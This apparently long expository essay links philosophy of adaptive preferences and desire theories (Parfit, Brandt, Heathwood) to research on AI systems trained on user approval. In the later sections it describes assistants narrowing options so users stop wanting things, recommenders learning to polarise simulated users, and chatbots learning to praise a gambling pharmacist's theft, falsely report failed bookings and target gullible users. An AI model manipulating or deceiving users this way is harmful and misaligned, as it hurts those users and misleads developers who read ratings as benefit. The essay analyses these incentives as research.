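Terlazzo (2018), in *Must Adaptive Preferences Be Prudentially Bad for Us?*, argues that the same adaptive preference can be good for a person when judged from one point in time and bad when judged from another. She appeals to *transformative experiences*, which change what a person values. After such an experience, what a woman has come to want may be better for her than what she would otherwise have wanted. Before it, she might still have been better off going through a different transformation, one that did not fit her wants to poor options. Terlazzo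 thinks both claims hold on all the most widely defended accounts of well-being. If Terlazzo is right, someone who meets the woman afterwards may do best to serve the preference she now has, while someone who could affect which preference she forms has a reason not to give her that one.

### Who gets to call a preference adaptive

Anyone who discounts adaptive preferences needs a way to identify them, and mistakes are serious because a person whose preferences are wrongly discounted loses her say. Begon (2020), in *Disability, Rationality, and Justice*, distinguishes preferences that are an unreliable guide to a person's own interests from those that are an unreliable guide to just policy. She holds that neither kind is autonomous but that only the first is irrational. A wheelchair user might sensibly lose interest in jobs in buildings he cannot enter, but a government would still be wrong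 to treat his lack of interest as proof that the buildings don't need to change.

Serene Khader, a philosopher who writes about women and development, offers a definition for aid workers and others who have to act on such judgments. She calls a preference inappropriately adaptive if it is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, if she formed it under conditions that did not support basic flourishing, and if we would expect her to change it under better ones. The definition therefore uses both an objective standard and a prediction about the person's own attitudes. Khader wants practitioners who suspect that a preference is inappropriately adaptive to start a conversation with the person, because women who appear to accept deprivation are often trading one part of their well-being for another. Many people without philosophical training seem to be similarly cautious. *Adaptive Preferences: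 An Empirical Investigation of Feminist Perspectives* surveyed opinions about a woman who endures domestic violence. Respondents often attributed adaptive attitudes to her but tended to see those attitudes as rational and free.

The dispute is sharpest over disability. Elizabeth Barnes notes in *Disability and adaptive preference* (2009) that a growing number of disabled people report that they are fine. A sceptic can always reply that they have merely adapted, but Barnes objects that this reply assumes what it needs to prove. Contentment with a disability looks suspicious only if we already believe that disability makes a life worse, and what disabled people say about their lives is some of the best evidence on that question. Once the sceptic has discounted their testimony, nothing they say could change his mind. Stramondo argues in *Bioethics, Adaptive Preferences, and Judging the Quality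 of a Life with Disability* (2021) that neither of the two common accounts of adaptive preferences, based on autonomy and on well-being, supports a blanket claim that disabled people misjudge their quality of life.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Disability and Well-Being*, the assumption that disabled people are badly off has contributed to the practice of valuing their lives less when setting healthcare priorities. A health service that uses quality-adjusted life years could ignore what disabled people say about their own lives, on the grounds that they have adapted, and rely instead on ratings from members of the public who have never been disabled.

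### When someone chooses the constraint

In most of these cases, the constraint existed for reasons other than changing what people wanted, and their preferences adapted to it. But if an AI system is scored on a person's satisfaction and can affect which options she has, it scores higher when she stops wanting the ones she would otherwise complain about lacking.

Suppose a swimming class near Alice's home would suit her, but she would grumble for weeks about the early starts. Her assistant never mentions the class and fills her mornings with other things. A few months later, she says she was never much of a swimmer. The assistant told her nothing false and didn't try to persuade her of anything. It narrowed her options, and she adapted to them herself. Bruckner's test would probably not help her, since she might well endorse her indifference to swimming if anyone asked.

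Elster's distinction between adaptation and manipulation is hard to apply to this case, because the assistant creates the constraint but Alice changes her own mind in response. His warning against looking for a culprit also applies much less here. Rulers can benefit from resignation that they did nothing to cause, but if Alice's resignation raises the assistant's score, training will favour whatever caused it.

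Dorsey's objection matters less here too. He may be right that an adaptive history does not make a preference bad for the person who has it, and Alice may be well off without swimming. But the developers are using her satisfaction as evidence that the assistant benefits her, and that evidence is weak if the assistant made her satisfied by keeping from her the things she might have missed.

Following Elster's test of reversal, developers could check for adaptation by restoring the missing options for a random group of users and seeing whether their old preferences return. This would detect shallow adaptation, but not the lifelong kind that Nussbaum describes. Longer training might also make the test less useful, because a preference that returns lowers the score again, so training would tend to favour changes that last.

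## Whether abandoned desires still count

When someone permanently loses a desire, she will never again have it and fail to satisfy it. Whether the change leaves her worse off then depends on whether a desire can affect how well her life goes after she has stopped having it. Desire theorists disagree about this, and the question matters for AI because a system scored on desire satisfaction could raise its score by removing the desires that are hardest to satisfy.

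### Desires that lapse and desires that don't

*Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) begins with an easy case, desires that are conditional on their own persistence. Someone may want to go swimming later, when the moon rises, but only if she still feels like it then. Once a *conditional preference* like this has gone, nobody has a reason to satisfy it. Many everyday desires are like this. We want the thing because we expect to enjoy having it or to be upset without it, and neither would happen if we had stopped wanting it.

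Other desires have no such condition. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger on a train who tells him about her ambitions. By the end of the journey he strongly wants her to succeed, although he knows that they will never meet again and that his desire won't last. In a longer example, he spends fifty years working to save Venice and paying into a preservation fund. At any time during those years, he would have said that he wanted Venice saved even if he later stopped caring. Then he develops a new passion and does stop caring. If we count desires by both strength and duration, those of the fifty years may outweigh everything he will want in the few years he has left. It would then be worse for him to stop paying, even though he will never want to pay again.

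Other people may disregard a conditional preference once it has gone, but that doesn't entitle them to get rid of it. The swimmer won't mind missing her swim if she turns out to be too tired, but she could reasonably object if a friend who didn't want to go had tired her out on purpose. People also rarely say whether a preference is conditional. Alice was unusually clear, because she expected her resolve to lapse and told her assistant to refuse her later requests for unhealthy food anyway.

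### Brandt's birthday present

Once some desires are unconditional, a benefactor needs a rule for adding up desires held at different times. The philosopher Richard Brandt thought that no plausible rule existed. In Brandt's *Two Concepts of Utility* (1982), a father must choose between a Greek lexicon and a ten-speed bicycle for his son's twentieth birthday, and wants to satisfy his son's desires as fully as possible. From age 6 to 18, the son's desire for a bicycle has a strength of 10, and he has no desire for a lexicon. From 19 until some time after 20, his desire for the lexicon has a strength of 15 and his desire for the bicycle a strength of 5. After that, his desire for the lexicon drops to 1, while his desire for the bicycle stays at 5. The father knows all this in advance, so the difficulty is not a lack of information.

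The father could count every desire, whenever his son has it. Suppose the interest in Greek lasts through ages 19 and 20 and the son dies on his 81st birthday. Counting each year once, the bicycle scores 440 and the lexicon 90. Brandt understandably finds this procedure artificial, since most of the bicycle's lead comes from sixty years of mild preference that the son may hardly ever think about. If the father ignores desires from before the day of the gift, the bicycle still wins, by 305 to 75. If he counts only what his son wants on that day, the lexicon wins by 15 to 5, though it will probably go unused from the following year.

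Brandt also describes a counterexample to each shortcut. The counterexample to ignoring past desires is a sceptic who rebelled against a religious upbringing and for most of his life wants no priest at his deathbed. When the time comes he weakens, as he feared he would, and asks for one. Some people will be uneasy about simply sending for the priest. The counterexample to ignoring future desires is someone who badly wants an expensive wedding and afterwards wishes very much that the money had been spent on something durable.

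Letting later desires overrule earlier ones is no safer. Bricker's *Prudence* (1980) considers a man who achieves all the goals of his youth and regards them with disgust in old age. Bricker thinks we must judge whether someone was prudent by his own concept of the good, but this man has held two different concepts. Brandt describes a person who enjoys something for many years and then, near the end of his life, wishes intensely that he had lived a spartan life of intellectual achievement. Brandt does not believe that whoever provided it made a mistake.

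Brandt concludes that benefactors may do better to aim at happiness. A happiness theorist can easily explain why benefactors should disregard the past, since nobody can now make a past moment happier, whereas people can often still satisfy a past desire. He does leave desire theorists the fallback of applying their theory only where the relevant desire is roughly stable. That might be good enough for fathers buying presents, but it offers much less protection against an assistant that can make a stable desire unstable.

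### Counting only what a person wants at the time

Heathwood (2006), in *Desire Satisfactionism and Hedonism*, replies to Brandt with a *concurrence condition*, on which a person benefits from getting something only if she wants it at the time. Suppose Heathwood has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but a week before the party his taste changes to easy listening. Playing rock and roll would force on him something he no longer wants. The condition also explains why present desires alone can't determine what is best for someone. If he will want pushpin, a simple children's game, for one more day and poetry for the rest of his life, he is better off with a lifetime of poetry. Heathwood doubts that idealised preferences would avoid the problem, because a fully informed person can change his mind too.

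In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the moral philosopher R. M. Hare distinguished three kinds of preference. A *now-for-now* preference is a present preference about the present, a *now-for-then* preference is a present preference about a later time, and a *then-for-then* preference is one the person will have at that later time about that time. Hare held that prudence requires an overriding preference for satisfying now-for-now and then-for-then preferences as fully as possible. On his view, now-for-then preferences, which include most plans, matter only as far as they match what the person will want when the time comes.

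Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers a harder case, in which the decision itself determines the later preference. You know that if you marry you will prefer being single, and that if you stay single you will prefer being married. Deferring to your later self doesn't help, because your choice determines which later self you will have. Bykvist argues that you should compare how you would feel about each life while leading it, and ignore how you would feel about the life you didn't choose. On this view, if you would rate married life at −2 while married and single life at −5 while single, you should marry.

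These views are attractive when desires change by themselves, but riskier when the benefactor can change them. The version of the theory that Heathwood likes best counts believing that one is getting what one wants, whether or not the belief is true. So it is good for Heathwood to believe for decades that rock and roll is coming, and then, once his taste has changed, to believe that easy listening is coming. An assistant scored this way could promise a person almost anything, as long as it changed her desire before the promise came due. *Concurrent Awareness Desire Satisfactionism* gives no credit for the false promise, because it requires that the desired thing happen while she wants it and that she be aware of it. But the assistant's score still wouldn't drop for breaking the promise, because she would no longer have the desire by the due date.

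### Counting past selves

Dorsey defends the opposite approach. In *Prudence and Past Selves* (2018), he argues that people can still benefit their past selves, and that traditional accounts of prudence have trouble accommodating this. Part of his reasoning is that someone who expects her future self to cooperate by continuing her present projects seems to owe her past self the same. According to Heathwood, Dorsey holds in a later book that a person's past values affect her reasons as much as her present ones.

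Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher who works on decision theory, prefers a compromise. He treats a person's decision as affecting a series of selves, and thinks she should choose by a weighted average of what her past, present and future selves value. The simplest version gives every self the same weight. In an example in *Diachronic or Counterfactual?* (2025), which builds on Bykvist's work, attitudes of 10 and −3 from two equally long periods of a life add up to 7.

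### The boat and the trains

Whether abandoned desires count can determine whether an assistant gains by changing what someone wants. Suppose a satisfied desire adds its strength to the score, a frustrated desire subtracts its strength, and any money and effort spent are also subtracted. A woman wants to restore an old boat. Her desire has a strength of 10, and the work would take 8 in money and effort. If the assistant helps her, the score is 10 − 8 = 2. It could instead replace her interest in the boat with an interest in an easier hobby. She would want the hobby with a strength of 6, and the change would take 2 in total money and effort. If the lost desire no longer counts, replacement scores 6 − 2 = 4, which is better than helping. If it still counts, replacement scores 6 − 10 − 2 = −6, which is much worse.

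Another case makes that argument for counting lost desires look weaker. As a boy, a man wanted above all to drive trains, whether or not he would still care as an adult. He lost interest long ago and now wants to plant an orchard, which he can't do if he joins the railway. As before, the trains are worth 10 at a cost of 8, and the orchard is worth 6 at a cost of 2. If lost desires count, the trains score 10 − 6 − 8 = −4 and the orchard scores 6 − 10 − 2 = −6, so the assistant should steer him towards the railway. If they don't count, the orchard scores higher, at 4 against −14 for the trains.

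| Which desires count | Ann: restore the boat / replace the desire | The man: drive trains / plant the orchard |
|---|---|---|
| Those the person has when the thing happens | 2 / **4** | −14 / **4** |
| All of them, whenever the person has them | **2** / −6 | **−4** / −6 |
| Those the person has when the assistant chooses | **2** / −12 | −14 / **4** |

A rule that lets later desires overrule earlier ones gives the same results as the first row. Ignoring lost desires therefore rewards an assistant for making people lose them, while counting them all means serving wishes people have outgrown.

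Pettigrew's weights can give the attractive answer in both cases, but no single weight does so for desires of every strength. If a lost desire counts for a fraction *w* of its strength, replacing Ann's desire scores 4 − 10*w*, which is less than 2 whenever *w* is above 0.2. The man should still plant his orchard as long as *w* is below 0.9, so any weight between 0.2 and 0.9 works for both. But an optimizer is not limited to hobbies of strength 6. With *w* at 0.5, replacing Ann's desire scores higher once the assistant finds a hobby that is as easy to satisfy and that she can come to want with a strength above 9. At the same weight, a childhood wish with a strength above 18 would send the man to the railway. Raising the weight protects Ann against stronger replacement desires, but it also allows weaker childhood wishes to override what the man wants now.

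The rule in the third row of the table gives the right answer in both cases without any weights. Ann still wants the boat when the assistant makes its choice, and does not yet want the new hobby, so replacement satisfies no current desire and frustrates one of strength 10. Brandt expected this rule to attract the most sympathy as a practical matter. As an account of benefit, though, it conflicts with the claim that every part of a person's life matters equally, which Parfit thinks all plausible theories of self-interest share. Parfit says that if we think it wrong to override someone's present desires for her own good, that is because we would infringe her autonomy.

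An assistant also makes many choices, and training adds up its score over the whole run. Suppose each day is scored by the desires Ann has that day. Replacing her desire for the boat causes one or two bad days and then years of good ones, so the assistant gets a higher total by replacing it, much as it does under Heathwood's condition. The developers could instead score every day by the desires she had at the start, but the assistant would then keep working on the boat long after she had lost interest on her own.

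### Whether it matters how the desire was lost

Ann would lose her desire because it was inconvenient for her assistant, whereas the man lost his by growing up. Perhaps whether a lost desire counts should depend on how it was lost.

According to Parfit, a person can plausibly ignore a past desire if it rested on a value judgement or an ideal that they have since rejected. But many desires disappear without any such change of mind. From the age of 7 to 24, Parfit most wanted to be a poet, and he wanted this whether or not he would still want it later. He lost the desire without ever deciding that poetry was less worthwhile. More things are worthwhile than one person can care about, and he came to care about other things.

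The man who wanted to drive trains is probably in the same position. He may think as highly of the job as he did then, so a rule that excuses only changes of mind would wrongly still count his childhood wish. The rule would also wrongly let Ann's assistant satisfy it by persuading her that old boats are a waste of time.

Parfit makes an exception for changes of mind that we regard as corruptions, and talking Ann out of her boat might be one. But it is hard to decide who should judge what counts as a corruption. In an example Parfit takes from the philosopher Thomas Nagel, a young man who values risk and strong emotions foresees that in twenty years he will value security and status. He considers that change a corruption now but will consider it maturity later. Parfit argues that the young man must give priority to the values he now accepts, because he can't treat something he believes to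 be worthless as equally justified. An assistant choosing on his behalf has no such reason to side with either the younger man or the older one. Its developers would need an objective standard for which values are better before they could call the change a corruption.

A simpler rule would count a lost desire only if the assistant caused the loss. This gives the right answer for both Ann and the man, but it also penalises honest help. Suppose the assistant truthfully tells Ann that the hull is rotten beyond repair, and she loses interest. The assistant caused the loss, so the rule deducts 10 points.

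Heathwood would doubt that what causes a desire to change matters so much. In his variant on the case of Faith, the would-be astronaut, she thinks a little more instead of taking a pill, and he sees no mistake in either case. Even if he is right about a choice Faith makes for herself, it does not follow that an assistant may prolong her deliberation because it has predicted the outcome.

Under Dorsey's rule, an act cannot create the desire that justifies it, so we don't need to ask about causes in general. The rule protects Ann because she would want the new hobby only if the assistant replaced her desire, so replacement scores −12. But Dorsey also counts past desires, and the rule doesn't exclude the man's boyhood desire to drive trains, since he had it whatever he does now. The railway therefore comes out ahead again, −4 to −6.

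Any rule based on causes would also require the optimizer to know a great deal. Brandt lists many ways desires change: people mature, drop passing fancies, become addicted, or realise that they have limited time left. Some desires only seem to go away, as hunger does after a meal. To find out whether it caused Ann to lose interest in the boat, the assistant would have to know what she would have wanted if it had acted differently. She might have tired of sanding by the spring anyway, but nobody can observe what would have happened.

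Suppose the developers deal with this uncertainty by penalising the assistant for a lost desire in proportion to *p*, the estimated probability that the assistant caused the loss. Replacing Ann's desire then scores 4 − 10*p*, which is higher than the score for helping her whenever *p* is below 0.2. Training would favour changes that look like the ordinary drift of a person's interests, such as a slow loss of enthusiasm over a busy winter. Better predictions of how Ann's desires would develop on their own would make the estimate of *p* more accurate, but an assistant with the same predictions could use them to choose which desires to weaken, and when, to avoid suspicion.

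## When a target gives a system reason to change what people want

Whether Ann's assistant gained by replacing her interest in the boat depended on which of her desires the score counted. Carroll and colleagues, who devised the example of Alice and her assistant, built a general model for such questions. Developers can use it to work out, before training a system, whether the highest-scoring behaviour under a target includes changing what the person wants.

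### A reward function for each state of mind

Reinforcement learning usually relies on a single reward function, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*), and treats the task as a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Carroll and colleagues extend this to a *dynamic reward Markov decision process*, which has five parts:

- *S*, the possible states of the world outside the person.
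- Θ, her possible *cognitive states*. A cognitive state θ covers anything that affects how she evaluates what the system does, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions.
- *A*, the actions open to the system.
- A family of reward functions, *R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*; θ), with one for each cognitive state.
- A transition rule, *T*(*s′*, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), which gives the probability of each next state of the world and each next cognitive state.

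The system can affect the person because her next cognitive state, θ′, may depend on its action. The family of reward functions lets her evaluate a situation from a state of mind she won't be in when it arises. For example, Alice can have a view on Monday about whether the assistant should order fast food on Friday, even if her view will have changed by then. The same action can therefore have several scores, and the developers must choose which one to train on.

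Carroll and colleagues take a person's reward function to be whatever the best available learning method would infer from her at the time. They doubt that any method could recover a "true" reward function behind her changing answers. Their idea of influence is therefore very broad, and covers both an assistant that truthfully tells Ann her hull is rotten and one that talks her out of liking boats.

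A policy π is optimal with respect to a cognitive state θ if it maximises E[Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; θ)], the expected total reward when every step is evaluated using the same θ. A problem is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy is optimal with respect to every cognitive state the person could reach. Developers must then favour some of those states over others.

To say that a system influenced someone, we also need to know what would have happened otherwise. The model supplies an *inaction policy*, π₀, which always takes an action that amounts to doing nothing. Let *h* be the *horizon*, the number of steps over which the system adds up reward. A policy π influences the person if

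P(θ₀, …, θₕ₋₁ | π) ≠ P(θ₀, …, θₕ₋₁ | π₀).

In words, her cognitive states are likely to develop differently under π than they would if the system did nothing. A target creates an *influence incentive* if this is true of every policy optimal under it. If even one optimal policy leaves her development unchanged, the target creates no such incentive, although training might still produce an optimal policy that changes it.

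### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the paper's main example, Bob's AI system can either expose him to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and a single step of inaction returns him to his natural state. In his natural state, Bob scores each exposure at −100 and each step of inaction at 10, even for steps when he is a conspiracy theorist. As a conspiracy theorist, he scores exposure at 100 and inaction at −100. The problem is normatively ambiguous because the best policy under natural Bob's scores is never to show him conspiracy theories, while the best policy under the influenced Bob's scores is always to show them.

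The developers could let Bob evaluate each step as he is when it happens. This is the *real-time reward* objective:

maximise E[Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; θₜ)].

Or they could let him look back at the end and evaluate the whole run from there, which is the *final reward* objective:

maximise E[Σ *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; θₕ)].

Real-time reward and final reward differ only in the subscript on θ. Under real-time reward, the natural Bob evaluates the first exposure and the influenced Bob evaluates the later ones. Over three steps, constant exposure therefore scores −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, while inaction scores 10 + 10 + 10 = 30. Under final reward, the influenced Bob evaluates the first exposure too.

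| Horizon | Real-time: expose / do nothing | Final: expose / do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 / **10** | **100** / 10 |
| 2 | 0 / **20** | **200** / 20 |
| 3 | **100** / 30 | **300** / 30 |
| 4 | **200** / 40 | **400** / 40 |
| 5 | **300** / 50 | **500** / 50 |

At each of these horizons, either exposure alone or inaction alone does at least as well as any mixture of the two. Real-time reward therefore gives the system an incentive to influence Bob from the third step, and final reward gives it an incentive to turn him into a conspiracy theorist even if it acts only once. Final reward is attractive because people often judge things better in hindsight, but Bob's hindsight is a result of the influence he is judging.

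A defender of real-time reward might say that if the numbers are right, Bob is better off as a conspiracy theorist. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can compare one Bob's 100 points with the other's. We might try to protect the natural Bob by letting him strengthen his objection to −1,000 or −10,000 as the horizon grows, but the influenced Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop.

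The comparison causes trouble even when a person's possible selves agree about what the system should do. In another of their examples, a person initially scores inaction at 5 and influence at 0. After being influenced, she scores inaction at 25 and further influence at 20. Both versions of her prefer inaction. Over five steps, constant inaction scores 25, but influencing her four times and then stopping scores 0 + 20 + 20 + 20 + 25 = 85. The system gets the higher total by moving her to a state in which she scores both options higher.

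### What the numbers leave out

Suppose the person is Diana instead of Bob, and she is tired and scrolling on her phone on the couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise, which she dislikes while tired and welcomes once she has some energy. Carroll and colleagues give this case the same states, transitions and rewards as Bob's, but many people would be happier about the nudge than about the conspiracy theories. Any rule based only on the mathematical structure must treat the two cases alike. An incentive to influence what people want therefore doesn't prove that a target is bad, and developers need another standard to tell which changes are acceptable.

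It is also often unclear what the inaction policy would be. A news feed, for example, has to show something. Carroll and colleagues count showing ordinary news as inaction in one of their examples, but they admit this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

Kanwal and Tran (2026) go further in *Constructive Alignment*, drawing on psychology and behavioural economics to argue that people construct their preferences through interaction, including with the tools they use and with whoever asks them what they want. In one classic experiment, people favoured a medical treatment more when its description gave survival rates instead of the equivalent death rates. If asking someone what she wants helps to form her preferences, developers cannot record those preferences first and then deal with influence separately.

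Kanwal and Tran conclude that alignment should govern how preferences develop, so that the process remains coherent, grounded in knowledge, free of manipulation and acceptable to the person on reflection. This seems a reasonable response to Diana's case, where preventing all influence would defeat the purpose of having a trainer. But it also leaves more to specify, since somebody has to say what counts as coherent or manipulative.

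### Which objectives training resembles

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are the clearest case of real-time reward. Developers usually score each recommendation by engagement, such as whether the user clicks, which depends on her state of mind at that moment. If earlier recommendations have made her more inclined to click, her later clicks still earn full reward.

RLHF is harder to classify because the result depends on what counts as a step. If each *token*, the small unit of text that a language model produces, counts as a step, the standard method resembles final reward. The rater normally reads the whole answer before judging it, and by then it has affected her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this helps to explain why training can favour flattery, an authoritative tone or hiding information. If the whole answer counts as one step, the same method looks *myopic*,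 meaning that each action earns only its immediate reward, *R*(*sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*; θₜ). Training a chatbot on a thumbs-up after each turn of a conversation would be closer to real-time reward, and training it on one rating at the end would be closer to final reward.

These matches are only approximate. They assume, among other things, that the system has enough information to tell which cognitive state a person is in, and that people in the same state change in the same ways. In practice, a reward model combines the judgments of many people in many moods. The incentive is also to influence whoever gives the feedback. If hired raters judge the answers, training rewards influence over the raters, and a chatbot's users are influenced only to the extent that the same methods work on them.

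### Why long horizons favour influence

For Bob, exposure pays because one bad step buys an unlimited number of good ones. Carroll and colleagues prove a general version of this for real-time reward. Their theorem covers finite models without randomness, in which the person has two possible cognitive states. She moves from the initial one to the other only if the system takes a particular action in a state it can reach, and she can never move back. (Bob's case falls slightly outside the theorem, since he recovers whenever the system stops.)

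Let *r̄* be the average reward per step over an endless run. Suppose some policy earns a higher *r̄* once the person has changed than any policy can earn without changing her, by more than some ε > 0. Then, by the theorem, real-time reward creates an influence incentive if the horizon is long enough.

The proof compares two growing totals. The system can take the shortest route to the point where influence is possible, change the person, and then follow the better policy. Getting there and changing her may lower the system's total, but only by a fixed amount, whereas the advantage afterwards grows by roughly the same amount with every step. In a finite model, there is also a limit to how far any policy that leaves her alone can get ahead of its own long-run average. So there is a single horizon long enough for influence to beat all of those policies.

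Even a tiny long-run gain can give a system reason to change what someone wants. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Alice rates her assistant 6 every week. If the assistant spent ten weeks wearing down her interest in cooking, she would rate the assistant 3 during those weeks and 6.1 every week afterward. The assistant would lose 30 points over the ten weeks and regain 0.1 a week, so influence would produce a higher total over any horizon longer than 310 weeks. Someone looking at her ratings would see little difference between 6 and 6.1, but that difference is enough to favor influence if an optimizer simply adds up reward.

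The theorem assumes that a point of reward counts equally whenever it comes. Developers often *discount* later rewards, which limits the value of a small permanent gain. If each week counts one percent less than the week before, Alice's assistant loses about 29 points in the ten bad weeks and gains only about 9 in all the later ones. Influencing Alice would then never raise its total discounted reward, however long the horizon. But a gain of 0.5 a week would be worth about 45 points, so discounting protects Alice only if the changes open to the assistant would add little reward.

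### Why short horizons are no cure

If long horizons encourage influence, developers could try short ones. A system trained over five steps can't learn a plan that takes six, and it may not have time to make up the reward it loses by following a shorter plan. In Bob's case, a myopic system would leave him alone if he started in his natural state. But if he were already a conspiracy theorist, it would keep exposing him to conspiracy theories, because exposure immediately scores 100 and inaction scores −100.

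Some kinds of influence raise a system's score immediately and do harm later. The standard example is clickbait, which attracts more clicks today but leaves users disillusioned with the recommendations. With invented numbers, suppose an ordinary news item earns 2 points and a clickbait headline earns 3, but after the clickbait nothing earns more than 1 point a day. A system with a one-day horizon chooses the clickbait. Over five days, that choice earns at most 3 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 7 points, while ordinary news earns 10. The longer horizon removes the incentive here because the user's disillusionment lowers the total score. Carroll and colleagues report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

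A longer horizon may, however, introduce other kinds of influence, such as building a habit of compulsive use, which takes time to establish and then increases the system's reward for months. There is also not always a single horizon length above or below which influence is optimal. In one of the paper's constructed examples, influence is optimal only for horizons from 6 to 15 steps.

A system's horizon can also be hard to determine. Suppose developers train a recommender to choose whichever video has the highest predicted watch time for the rest of the session. It chooses one video at a time without planning ahead, but each round of retraining uses data from sessions that the previous version shaped, so the predictions come to include the effects of its own later recommendations. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining converges on the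 same policy as reinforcement learning over the whole session.

### Tracing influence through causes

Developers who look for an influence incentive by comparing policies need to know how people would change and how they would then evaluate things. A rougher method requires only a map of what affects what. *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) draws such maps as *causal influence diagrams*, in which arrows connect a system's decision, the utility it maximises and other variables. For a recommender system, one arrow runs from its choice of posts to the user's opinions, and another from her opinions to her clicks.

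Everitt and colleagues define an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable such as her opinions. Suppose the system's actual decision stays the same, but she has the opinions that some other decision would have produced. The incentive exists if her opinions would then make a difference to expected utility under every optimal policy. They prove that this is possible only if the diagram has a path from the decision through the variable to the utility. Even with such a path, some choices of numbers create the incentive and others may not, so developers can't tell from the diagram how strong the incentive is.

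The definition separates what would be useful to control from what the system can control. A recommender might score higher if its user had held different opinions from the start, but it cannot change the opinions she started with. *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020) criticised an earlier definition for counting events that a system could not feasibly bring about, which overstated the incentives that shape its behaviour.

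Carroll and colleagues use a broader definition than Everitt and colleagues, one that also counts side effects. Suppose developers reward a system only for acting as randomly as possible. If random recommendations happen to change people's opinions, every optimal policy influences them, even though changing their opinions does not improve its score. This is an influence incentive under Carroll and colleagues' definition, but not under Everitt and colleagues' causal definition.

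Both definitions are useful. A user whose opinions have changed may not care whether the change raised the system's score. But when influence does raise the score, we can expect a more capable optimizer to find more effective ways to influence people, while there is no similar general reason to expect side effects to grow with capability.

### Incentive, ability and behaviour

An influence incentive is a property of the best policies under a target, and a trained system may not follow any of those policies. A system may be able to change people but have no incentive to, because the change would lower its score. It may also have an incentive but never find it during training. A badly trained system may change people's attitudes without any incentive to do so, because it has not found the best policy.

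Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) make this distinction in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*. User tampering is *learnable* if a recommender can change users' interests and would earn more reward by doing so. A recommender *exploits* it if, in at least one situation, it recommends something different from what it would have recommended after the same training in a world where recommendations could not affect users' later preferences. A system can do this without interfering with its reward function, which still counts clicks as the developers intended. Kasirzadeh and Evans therefore argue that several methods for preventing systems from tampering with their reward functions do not work against user tampering.

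They tested the idea on simulated users. In each run, a recommender chose 30 political articles to show one user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A user on the strong left, for example, began with a 40 percent chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10 percent chance for each of the other two kinds. Each time the recommender showed partisan users an article from the opposing side, their chance of clicking on articles from their own side rose, up to 75 percent.

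The recommender learned a three-stage strategy for left-wing users. It spent most of the first quarter of the run finding out what they liked. In the second quarter it mainly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked on. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, by which time they had become more partisan. It did the reverse with right-wing users and showed centrists what they already liked. It used the same strategy on partisan users who were not in its training.

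Kasirzadeh and Evans built the polarising effect into the simulation, drawing on research in which exposure to opposing views on social media made some people more partisan. Their result therefore doesn't show how easily real recommendations polarise people. It shows that a standard learning method can discover such an effect without representing users' opinions, since the recommender received only its past recommendations and the resulting clicks. Polarising users also brought little extra reward. A simple alternative that recommended at random for the first third of the run and then kept to whichever source had done best earned a similar total. Even so, the recommender learned to polarise users each time the researchers retrained it.

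They chose a simple form of the learning method that provably approaches the best policy given enough training. The more powerful version common in industry has no such guarantee, and might have settled on a good, harmless policy even though a policy that involved tampering would have scored higher. So when developers see no influence in a system, the reason may be only that its training failed to find a policy that uses it.

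## What systems trained on approval have done

Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender could only choose which article to show. A chatbot can write anything, so it has far more ways to win a user's approval. Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested which of these ways chatbots would learn by training them to raise their ratings from simulated users (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024).

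### Training on simulated users

They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small language model that had already had safety training and at first gave mostly harmless answers. They trained it in four settings:

- *Therapy talk.* A user describes a temptation, such as gambling, drinking or theft, and gives higher ratings to a chatbot that encourages it.
- *Booking assistance.* A user asks for a flight or a restaurant table. The booking tool fails, but the user cannot see this.
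- *Action advice.* A user is unsure whether to do something harmful, such as neglecting medication. Users who go ahead have a good experience, which tends to raise their later ratings.
- *Political questions.* A user asks about a politicised topic in a way that reveals an opinion.

One language model wrote about 128,000 opening situations, and another usually played the user and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. In each round, the researchers labeled the highest-rated sixteenth of the conversations thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot to write more like the first group and less like the second, then repeated the process with the new version. They used Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, which suits such data because it does not require comparisons between two answers to the same request.

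Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds and became more extreme as training went on. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling habit was thinking of selling medication from work to buy lottery tickets. The trained chatbot called her plan clever and explained how to hide it. In the booking setting, it learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded, or to suggest that the user might not want to go after all. When users asked for advice, it left out the risks of what they were considering, and many more of them went ahead. Larger models from another family, Gemma-2, also learned harmful behaviour.

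In these runs, every user rewarded such tactics, which is unrealistic for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy setting with a mix of users. "Gameable" users rewarded encouragement, and the chatbot could read background notes describing them as gullible or overdependent on it. The other users preferred sound advice. Even when only 2 percent of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful plans while giving nearly everyone else appropriate advice.

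A calculation with invented numbers shows how encouraging only gameable users raises average ratings. Suppose most users rate sound advice 8 and encouragement 3, while gameable users rate sound advice 5 and encouragement 9. If 2 percent of users are gameable, giving everyone sound advice averages 7.94, encouraging everyone averages 3.12, and encouraging only the gameable users averages 8.02. A developer watching average satisfaction would hardly notice the gain of 0.08 over giving everyone sound advice, although each gameable user's rating has gone from 5 to 9.

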